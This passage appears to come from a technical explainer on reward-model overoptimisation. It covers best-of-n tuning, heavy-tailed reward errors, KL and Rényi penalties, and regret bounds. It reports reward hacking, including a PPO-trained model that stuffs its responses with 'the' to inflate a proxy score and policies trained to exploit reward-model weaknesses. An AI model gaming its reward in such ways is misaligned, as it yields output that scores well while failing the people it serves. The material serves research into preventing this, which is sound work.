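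A narrower claim does hold. Let u be a response's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, and let m(u) be the average true reward of responses at that rank. Best-of-n has average true reward f(n) = ∫ m(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du. Treating n as continuous, integrating by parts and differentiating gives

f′(n) = ∫ m′(u) uⁿ |log u| du.

Suppose m rises up to some rank p and falls after it. Dividing the integral by pⁿ does not change its sign but replaces uⁿ with (u/p)ⁿ. As n grows, that factor shrinks at ranks below p, where m is rising, and grows at ranks above p, where m is falling. The positive part of the integral therefore shrinks and the negative part grows in magnitude, so the slope can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. This means a single peak along the proxy ranking gives at most one peak in n. By the same argument with the signs reversed, a single trough along the ranking gives at most one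 trough in n.

Best-of-n gives each rank the same weight for every prompt, so the condition only has to hold for the curve averaged over prompts. A similar argument works for tilted policies, using the proxy score instead of the rank, but only for one prompt at a time. In the original crashing-program example, the true rewards in order of proxy score are 0, 1 and −1. This sequence has a single peak, so the decline after λ = 1.6 is permanent.

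The paper's test for telling the four patterns apart needs a similar correction. Khalaf and colleagues look at whether the true reward is rising or falling at the very bottom and very top of the ranking. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict that more optimisation will first raise the true reward and then lower it. But the outcome also depends on where the true reward peaks. Suppose it climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of the ranking and then declines steadily to 0 at the top. The average is 0.50 for one draw and 0.37 for the best of two, so optimisation lowers the true reward from the start.

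In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Khalaf and colleagues restate the theorem informally for any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose high-scoring responses as its setting increases. They again state no condition on the true reward. The single-peak condition is best treated as an assumption to check on data from the reward model being used.

### Finding the stopping point

When there is a single peak, a developer can find it by looking for the point where the slope is zero. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does this to tune the settings of best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

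Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr̂). At λ = 0 each response is equally likely to be picked, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. A developer can therefore keep n large and still optimise weakly, but must set both n and λ.

Best-of-Poisson, which the paper introduces, has only one. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Adding one guarantees at least one response. To find the distribution of the winner's rank, note that the guaranteed response has a rank below u with probability u, and that all the extra ones do with probability exp(−μ(1 − u)). Multiplying these and differentiating gives the density

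(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential factor is what tilting by rank would produce, and the other factor comes from the guaranteed response. Khalaf and colleagues calculated that, for the same average rank, best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats further from the base policy than the exactly tilted policy is. Researchers can therefore use it to see how a tilted policy would behave at many strengths without training a new one for each. The result assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which real scores are not. Converting real scores to ranks spreads them evenly but discards the size of the gaps between them, so the best μ does not translate directly into a KL penalty for a training run that uses the raw scores.

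HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It works in three steps.

1. Replace each proxy score with its rank in the sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Use the sample to estimate the slope of the average true reward at a given setting. For best-of-n, the slope has the same sign as the integral of m(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹. For soft best-of-n, it is the covariance between true reward and proxy rank within a set of n draws, averaged over many such sets.
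3. Search numerically for the setting at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number for best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, which it reaches at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy ranking. The average true reward under best-of-n is proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)], which is highest at n = √156 ≈ 12.5. The average is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12 or 13 draws and 0.32 for 80. HedgeTune found the correct stopping point.

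A second experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy that matched them except for the highest-scoring summaries, whose order it reversed. They measured quality as the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

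They also tested proxies whose errors arose from training. These were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. A larger reward model supplied the true reward. Where the true reward rose and then fell, choosing the right setting kept the policy at the peak. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimise. In further tests reported in their slides, tuning also reduced overoptimisation on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

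On those benchmarks, the true reward is easy to get by checking the answer. For open-ended writing, it has to come from another source, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest a language-model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. They describe the tuning as a one-time calibration. The tuning then finds where to stop according to the judge, so the result is only as good as the judge. They note that developers with preference data but no true scores can still find a good setting by trying several and comparing the results.

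The sample must also include responses that the proxy ranks highly enough. Best-of-n with 10,000 draws mostly returns responses from about the top 0.01%, and a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of these about nine times in ten. In the counterexample with two rises, if the sample missed everything above quantile 0.9999, the estimated true reward would rise steadily with n and HedgeTune would not find a stopping point. Labelling the responses that best-of-n returns at several values of n would concentrate the expensive judgements where the proxy's errors matter most. It would also show whether a zero slope marks a peak or a trough, which the search in the third step does not check.

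## Do rare, extreme errors in the reward make a KL penalty useless?

If the reward model's error is independent of the true reward, tilting the base policy towards the proxy cannot lower the true reward, provided the tilted policy exists. It does not exist when extremely high proxy scores are common enough under the base policy, because the sum Z that rescales the probabilities is then infinite. In that case the KL-penalised objective has no best policy, and some policies get an enormous proxy reward while staying so close to the base policy that the penalty is almost zero.

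What matters is how fast the probability of a high score shrinks as the score rises. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(tx) × P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the probability of a high score shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, whose tails shrink like 1/x² or 1/x³, are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A score with a tail of 1/x² exceeds 10 once in 100 draws, while a standard normal score does so less than once in 10²³ draws.

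### A large gain for almost no KL divergence

Suppose a response with a proxy score of 10⁴ has a base probability of 10⁻⁸, and all other scores are close to zero. Raising its probability to 10⁻³ adds 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is

10⁻³ × log(10⁻³/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats.

If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50 nats. Shifting the whole distribution by 10 achieves this minimum.

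The same gain requires even less KL divergence when the scores are more extreme. With a tail of 1/x², scores above 10⁶ have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ again adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

The general proof uses the same construction. The probability of scoring above a high threshold t is raised to c/t. This increases the average score by at least about c, with a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) × log[1/P(score > t)]. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. For the exponential tail e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm equals t, so the KL divergence stays near c nats however high t is.

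A heavier KL penalty does not help, because the penalty can be kept small at any weight by keeping the divergence close to zero. At such a small divergence, a light-tailed true reward can rise only slightly above its average under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, which is that optimisation brings essentially no improvement in the true reward. The true reward could drop far below its starting level at so little KL divergence only if it had a heavy lower tail, so that rare disasters could become more common with little increase in divergence.

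### What light tails guarantee

The limit on reward gains derived earlier for normal distributions holds more widely. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then every policy satisfies

|change in average reward| ≤ σ√(2 × KL).

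The bound also applies to the true reward, where it limits losses as well as gains. In the example with the score of 10⁴, the policy that gained 10 in proxy reward can change the true reward by at most 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. For somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

Mroueh connects the bound to experiments in which proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to √KL. The match is only approximate, since Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

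For tilted policies, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper limit with an exact formula:

gain in proxy reward = β × [KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ)].

This follows from averaging both sides of log(π_λ/π₀) = λr̂ − log Z under π_λ and then under π₀, and subtracting the second average from the first. When the scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the gain reaches the upper limit.

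These results bound the gain in proxy reward but do not show that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues conclude that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed and the true reward is unbounded above. Their printed proof is circular, but a short argument can replace it. Under independence, exp(λr̂) is the product of exp(λr*) and a factor that depends only on the error, and that factor does not affect the distribution of r*. The true reward therefore rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model and the same λ.

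This argument works only if the tails shrink faster than every exponential, which is stricter than their definition of light-tailed. For example, if the true reward is exponential with mean 1 and the error is exponential with mean 2, both are light-tailed, but Z is infinite for λ ≥ 0.5. For smaller λ, the average true reward stays under 2.

### Keeping only the highest scores

Kwa and colleagues also analysed a policy that keeps only the base policy's responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, much as best-of-n does when n is large. Keeping the top fraction q gives a KL divergence of log(1/q) nats from the base policy, which grows as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of the true reward, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward returns to its value under the base policy. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition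 than a heavy tail, but the usual heavy-tailed distributions meet it. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than every exponential, the average true reward grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

For example, suppose half of the base policy's responses are good (true reward 1) and half are poor (true reward 0). The table shows the share of good responses among those whose proxy score exceeds the threshold, for three kinds of independent error.

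| Threshold | Standard normal error | Exponential error (mean 1) | Power-law error (tail 1/x² from x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

To pass a threshold t, a good response needs an error above t − 1 and a poor one needs an error above t. With normal errors, that extra unit makes a poor response ever less likely to pass, relative to a good one, as t rises. With power-law errors, it hardly matters at high thresholds, where almost every response that passes does so because of a huge error.

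*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for continuous true rewards. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. When both the true reward and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true reward does, the proxy remains excellent.

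El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the true reward is bounded and the error follows a power law, even a correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the true reward doesn't justify selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa and colleagues simulated the effect on best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student's t), it rose and then fell, in most cases peaking at about 100 to 1,000 draws.

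### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 shorter texts sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the Starling scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier might indicate that the distribution is heavy-tailed. The Llama texts are more relevant to RLHF, because a real base policy does not generate random tokens.

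Sampling gives little information about responses too rare to appear in the sample, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. The paper reports an average score gain of 0.026, although the two scores it prints imply 0.019. Normally distributed scores would allow a gain of up to about five standard deviations at that divergence. A response this unlikely would need a score of about 13,000 to raise the average score by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats.

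The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the statistical tests also have weaknesses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard model for values above a high threshold or check whether their estimates were stable.

Later measurements agree with theirs on ordinary text. Aouad and colleagues used their gold reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that all four score distributions had a longer tail on the low side. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of a newer reward model's scores was close to that of a normal distribution, and illustrates this with 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a mathematics problem.

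These tests all measure reward models' scores, but the theory about true reward depends on the error, which is the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed proxy to have a heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how it could happen. If the proxy gives ordinary scores to a few disastrous responses, the error on those responses is enormous.

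### Would training find the bad policies?

A language model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward model has a highest score and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This alone gives little protection, because a single very large finite score is enough to cause the problem, as in the example with a score of 10⁴. The size of the maximum matters more. If all scores lie between −b and b, the gain is at most b√(2 × KL), so clipping scores to between −5 and 5 would limit the gain at 0.01 nats to about 0.7. Clipping loses information when extreme values are real, as with the profits and losses of a trading system.

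The theorem shows that policies with a huge proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence exist, but not whether training would reach one. Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response it never samples, and if a response has a base probability of 10⁻⁸, a run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of producing it. Kwa and colleagues think that training under a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might still rise.

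Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that ordinary training also uses KL divergence inefficiently. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on proxy gain at every n up to 10,000, while PPO and two other common training methods fell well below it. An algorithm that fails to find the most efficient policies for ordinary rewards may also fail to find the very efficient exploits that a heavy tail makes possible.

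Training finds an exploit more easily when each small step toward it raises the reward. Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward to which they had added an artificial heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later, it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Because each extra "the" raised the reward, the model did not have to find an extreme response by chance.

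### Errors that depend on quality

The argument that heavy-tailed errors let a policy gain high proxy reward with little KL divergence does not assume that errors are independent of response quality, but the guarantee for light-tailed errors does. The guarantee is therefore less secure, because real errors probably depend on response quality.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports scores for 10,000 responses from each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Correct answers then make up 63% of responses scoring above 2, but 50% of those above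 3, 26% of those above 4 and less than 1% of those above 6. Neither distribution has a heavy tail, yet the share of correct answers at high scores falls below the original half. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which the true reward only returns to its starting level.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, and found that the top-scoring wrong answers on a coding benchmark were polished rather than malformed. A search for bizarre token sequences would miss these errors.

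Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee fails even though the error is unbiased. The true reward is standard normal, and the proxy equals it except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where the proxy adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy region, so the true reward cannot approach a limit above 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because selection among the noisy responses still favours those with higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between the error and the true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

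Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the proxy threshold rises:

- no Goodhart effect, where the true reward approaches its maximum and stays correlated with the proxy;
- a benign effect, where the correlation fades among the selected responses but the true reward still approaches its maximum;
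- a weak effect, where the true reward stays below some level short of its maximum;
- a strong effect, where the true reward approaches its minimum.

Selecting responses with a higher learned reward provably raises the average true reward when the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance. If the true reward has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the average true reward among responses whose learned reward exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the error has the larger variance, selection can instead lower the true reward without limit, even though both distributions are normal. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average is about −m/4. A developer could detect this problem in ordinary responses, because the learned reward would be negatively correlated with the true reward from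 the start.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong effect, the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the true reward is low. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls from 1 towards its minimum of 0. They stress that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what happens when the error is independent of the true reward. But fewer responses pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears if we compare equal fractions of responses instead. Keeping the top 1 in 10,000 leaves an average true reward of about 0.0001 whichever power law the error follows. The damage in this example comes from how the error depends on the true reward, not from how heavy its tail is.

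El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thicker for worse responses. Selecting ever-higher scores then drives the true reward towards minus infinity.

### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

If KL divergence is too lenient towards large increases in rare responses, a stricter measure might limit the damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order a > 1:

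D_a = [1/(a − 1)] × log(average under π of (π/π₀)ᵃ⁻¹).

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1. At a = 2 it is the logarithm of coverage, so it is closely related to the χ² penalty. In the example with the score of 10⁴, the rare response adds 10⁻³ × 10⁵ = 100 to the coverage. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is therefore about 4.6, while the KL divergence is 0.01.

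The best policy under a Rényi limit of order a also differs in form from a tilted policy. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the policy gives zero probability to responses below some threshold s, multiplies the other base probabilities by (r̂ − s)^(1/(a−1)), and then rescales. At order 2, the multiplier for a response 20 points above the threshold is twice that for a response 10 points above it. Under a tilted policy with λ = 1, it would be about 22,000 times as large.

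Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward if the chance of a score more than x from the average shrinks at least as fast as exp(−xᶿ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This includes heavy tails with θ below 1, where limiting the KL divergence does not limit the gain, but it excludes power laws. For power laws, the order of the divergence must be high enough for the tail. For example, if the chance of a score above x is 1/x^1.5 under the base policy, scores above 10⁸ have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁷ adds at least 10 to the average score, but its order-2 divergence from the base policy is only about 0.01. Limiting a divergence of order above 3 would prevent this.

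Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. All runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from restraining the policy more strongly.

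They found the same contrast without altering the scores, by training a policy to exploit weaknesses in an existing reward model. Nonsensical text can receive extreme scores in this setting, so normal-looking scores on ordinary responses do not rule out a heavy tail once a policy is trained to exploit such weaknesses.

According to Lambert, KL divergence is still the usual choice in RLHF as of 2026. A Rényi penalty limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain from rare responses, but it does not correct the proxy's ranking of responses. If most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong, as in the example with two normal distributions, a policy that favours the highest scores will still favour wrong answers.

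## How much harm can a reward model with a small average error do?

A reward model can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose all true rewards and proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is right about every response except one. That response has a base probability of 10⁻⁴ and a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1, the highest of all.

The mean squared error under the base policy, ε², is 10⁻⁴ × 1² = 10⁻⁴, so the root mean square error, ε, is only 0.01. A developer who checked 1,000 sampled responses would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Optimisation is more likely to produce the bad response. Best-of-n draws it with probability 1% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000, and returns it whenever it is drawn. A policy trained to give that response every time has an average error of 1, a hundred times ε, because ε was measured on the base policy's responses,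 which differ from the optimised policy's.

### The change-of-distribution inequality

Let e = r̂ − r* be the error on a response to a given prompt. Reweighting by the ratio of probabilities turns an average under a new policy π into an average under the base policy:

average of |e| under π = average of (π/π₀) × |e| under π₀.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of e under π₀ is ε². The average square of π/π₀ under π₀ equals the average of π/π₀ under π, which is the coverage C. Therefore

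average error under π ≤ √(C ε²).

In the example, the policy that always gives the bad response has C = 10⁴, so the bound is √(10⁴ × 10⁻⁴) = 1, which equals the actual error. A policy that gives the bad response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy has C ≈ 101, so the bound is 0.1004, while the actual error is 0.1.

The two sides are equal only when the size of the error is proportional to π/π₀, which means the reward model is most wrong on the responses whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. If the errors were unrelated to the policy's changes, the average error would stay near its original level. But training for proxy reward moves a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the worst case deserves attention.

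A small KL divergence does not guarantee low coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the ratio π/π₀ for a response can be as large as about exp(K/p), where K is the KL divergence and p is the response's probability under the new policy. Errors can therefore grow exponentially even when the divergence is bounded. In the example, a policy 1 nat from the base can give the bad response about 16% of the time. If a better reward model makes the same error on a response with base probability 10⁻⁸, ε is 100 times smaller, but a policy 1 nat away can still give that response about 7% of the time. With coverage held fixed, the worst possible error would also be 100 times smaller.

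### A limit that no method can beat

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure regret, the true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the policy obtained. The method may sample from the base policy, see the probabilities of the samples and look up their proxy scores, but it never sees the true reward. For every such method, and for any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, they prove that some pair of true and proxy rewards gives a regret of at least

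¼ √(C ε²)

against a comparison policy with coverage at most C. More computation does not help.

In a simple example, the base policy's responses fall into 100 equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every response 0. The true reward is 0.1 in one group and 0 in the rest, so ε² = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. No method can tell from the scores which group is the good one. Any method must choose responses from at least one group no more than 1% of the time. If that is the good group, the method's average reward is at most 0.001. A policy that always answers from the good group has a coverage of C = 100 and gets a reward of 0.1. The method's regret against this policy is therefore at least 0.099, close to √(C ε²) = 0.1.

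The regret in this case is a missed improvement, because the base policy also earns only 0.001. A developer can always avoid harm by leaving the base policy alone. The theorem limits how much a flawed reward model can improve on the base policy, while the amount of harm depends on the method that uses the reward model.

### How best-of-n compares with the limit

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

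C log(1/ε)/n + √(n ε²),

once n is at least a constant times C log(1/ε). Here C is the coverage of the comparison policy.

The first term is the cost of drawing too few responses:

1. C is the average of π/π₀ under the comparison policy, so responses with a ratio above some level M make up at most a fraction C/M of what that policy produces.
2. For the other responses, one could imitate the comparison policy by accepting each draw from the base policy with a probability proportional to its ratio. About M log(1/ε) draws are almost certain to include one that is accepted.
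3. Best-of-n gets at least as much proxy reward as any other way of choosing from the same draws. Setting M = n/log(1/ε) gives the first term.

The second term is the loss from relying on the scores. Each of the n draws produces a given response with its base probability, so best-of-n returns that response with at most n times that probability. The coverage of best-of-n is therefore at most n, and the change-of-distribution inequality gives a bound of √(n ε²). When no two responses have the same score, the coverage is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

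The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so the bound is smallest at an intermediate n of order (C log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3). At that n, the regret is of order (C ε² log(1/ε))^(1/3). To compare two reward models, we can set C = 10 and ignore constants and logarithms.

| ε | Best n | Best-of-n bound | √(C ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 159 | 0.19 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 0.041 | 0.0032 |

Making the reward model ten times as accurate improves the best-of-n bound by a factor of 4.6 and the theoretical limit by a factor of 10. Huang and colleagues prove that a better choice of n cannot close this gap, because for every n there are cases with low coverage in which the regret of best-of-n is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. Drawing more responses helps the method find good ones but also makes it rely more heavily on the scores. Their own method, Inference-Time Pessimism, controls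 the two effects separately and reaches the limit.

With ε = 0.01, the second term passes 1 at n = 10,000, although no regret can exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed reward model, the harm levels off as n grows. The √n growth comes from choosing a new worst-case reward model for each n, with errors on about a fraction 1/n of responses. At n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the reward model could overrate 1% of responses by 0.1. If these always get the top scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, for an average error of 0.063. The single bad response in the first example adds only 0.01 at the same n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that stays finite as n grows, but it depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, which was 1 in the first example.

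Best-of-n does better when the comparison policy gives no response more than C∞ times its probability under the base policy. About C∞ log(1/ε) draws then give a regret of order √(C∞ ε² log(1/ε)), which matches the limit's dependence on ε apart from the logarithm. But C∞ can be far larger than C. If a comparison policy gives 0.1% of its probability to responses that together have a probability of 10⁻⁶ under the base policy, and otherwise matches the base policy, C is about 2 and C∞ is 1,000.

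C and C∞ are equal when answers are either right or wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the policy that gives only its correct answers makes each of them five times as likely, so C = C∞ = 5. With ε = 0.01, about 23 draws are enough, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the Phi-3-Mini language model and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, OASST (1.4 billion parameters), accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, ending 5.6% below the base policy's at n = 8,192. At the same n, the other three reward models (2 to 7 billion parameters) gave accuracies 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above the base policy's. On the harder MATH problems, even OASST caused no clear loss (+3.3%, with an uncertainty of about 4 points). The experiment confirms that too many draws can do harm, but the choice of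 reward model mattered more than the number of draws. It does not test the ε^(2/3) gap, because the answers were either right or wrong.

### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether mean squared error is the right measure of a reward model, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. They also doubt that average true reward means much when people only compare responses. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that a response beats one from the base policy. They measure the reward model's error, ε_pw, by how often its ranking of two base-policy responses differs from the true reward's ranking, counting a tie as half a win.

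Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithm. The worst cases for average reward depend on a few rare responses with very different true rewards, and such responses hardly affect a win rate. The result is consistent with that of Huang and colleagues because the two use different goals. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ε_pw does not ensure a small regret in average true reward. For example, if one response in 10,000 is disastrous, it loses the same comparison however low its true reward is, so the win rate does not reflect how much it lowers the average.

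Drawing too many responses still does harm. Best-of-n raises the probability of any response at most n-fold, so the chance that the two rewards rank its response and one from the base policy differently is at most n × ε_pw. If a reward model misjudges 10% of pairs, this bound reaches 1 at ten draws. Sriraman and Block remove the dependence on n by returning a random response from the top 1/M of those drawn, which makes the error term M × ε_pw. Their method is essentially the threshold policy that Kwa and colleagues studied, with M chosen to suit the reward model's accuracy.

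### Learning from a finite set of comparisons

So far ε has been a given number, but in practice it depends on how much data the developer collects and where. The regret of a trained policy has three parts:

- how much the reward model underrates the comparison policy;
- how far the comparison policy's proxy reward exceeds the trained policy's;
- how much the reward model overrates the trained policy.

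If training finds the candidate policy with the highest proxy reward, the second part is zero or negative. The first and third parts are each at most √(C ε²), where C is the coverage of the comparison policy for the first part and of the trained policy for the third. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will choose, so a guarantee for a method that just maximizes the proxy reward has to assume good coverage of every candidate.

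That is a very strong assumption for language models. Song and colleagues define its strictest form as a limit on π/π₀ for all policies and responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so the base model must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. A policy that always writes that text has a ratio above 10⁴⁶⁹.

Other guarantees need the data to cover only one good policy. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues explain that pessimistic methods, which lower their estimates where data are scarce, typically achieve such guarantees. These methods can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The base policy has C = 1, so the result is never much worse than the base policy. Overoptimisation is therefore partly due to the algorithm, not only to a lack of information. Huang and colleagues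 also prove that this kind of guarantee is impossible for general preferences, which need not follow from any reward function.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a case in which trusting the estimates fails even though the data cover the good policy well. In a simplified version, the base policy takes one common action half the time and splits the other half among 1,000 rare actions. The common action succeeds 75% of the time, and each rare action succeeds 50% of the time. The data consist of 1,000 choices and whether each succeeded. The common action appears about 500 times, so its estimate is close to 0.75. Most rare actions appear once or not at all, and about 170 of them succeed every time they appear, by luck.

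The base policy succeeds 62.5% of the time. Tilting it towards the estimated success rates at λ = 20 puts about 96% of the probability on the lucky actions and lowers the success rate to about 51%. A policy that always takes the common action would succeed 75% of the time, with a coverage of only 2. Liu proves that the failure persists with more data if the number of rare actions grows in proportion to the data. Liu also proves that a pessimistic estimator learns the right policy as the data grow.

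How many observations are enough? Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, answer this almost completely for a simple model in which each of S prompts has A possible responses and the learner sees noisy numerical rewards. Let m be the number of observations, and let C∞ be the largest ratio between the best penalised policy and the base policy. A pessimistic method has a regret of order

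λ S A C∞ / m with a strong KL penalty, and √(S A C∞ / m) with a weak one.

No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Regret here is how far the policy falls short of the maximum of the KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward. That objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the rewards lowers it by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error, and squared errors shrink as 1/m. This is why the rate is faster with a strong penalty, but the average true reward need not converge as fast.

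For one prompt with 1,000 responses, C∞ = 10 and λ = 5, reaching a loss of 0.1 takes about 500,000 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithms. These numbers do not apply to real language models, which have too many possible responses to rate separately and rely on networks that generalise from one response to another. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) allows for such generalisation and shows that coverage of a single policy is necessary and sufficient for the 1/m rate under a KL penalty. It also extends the method to pairwise comparisons.

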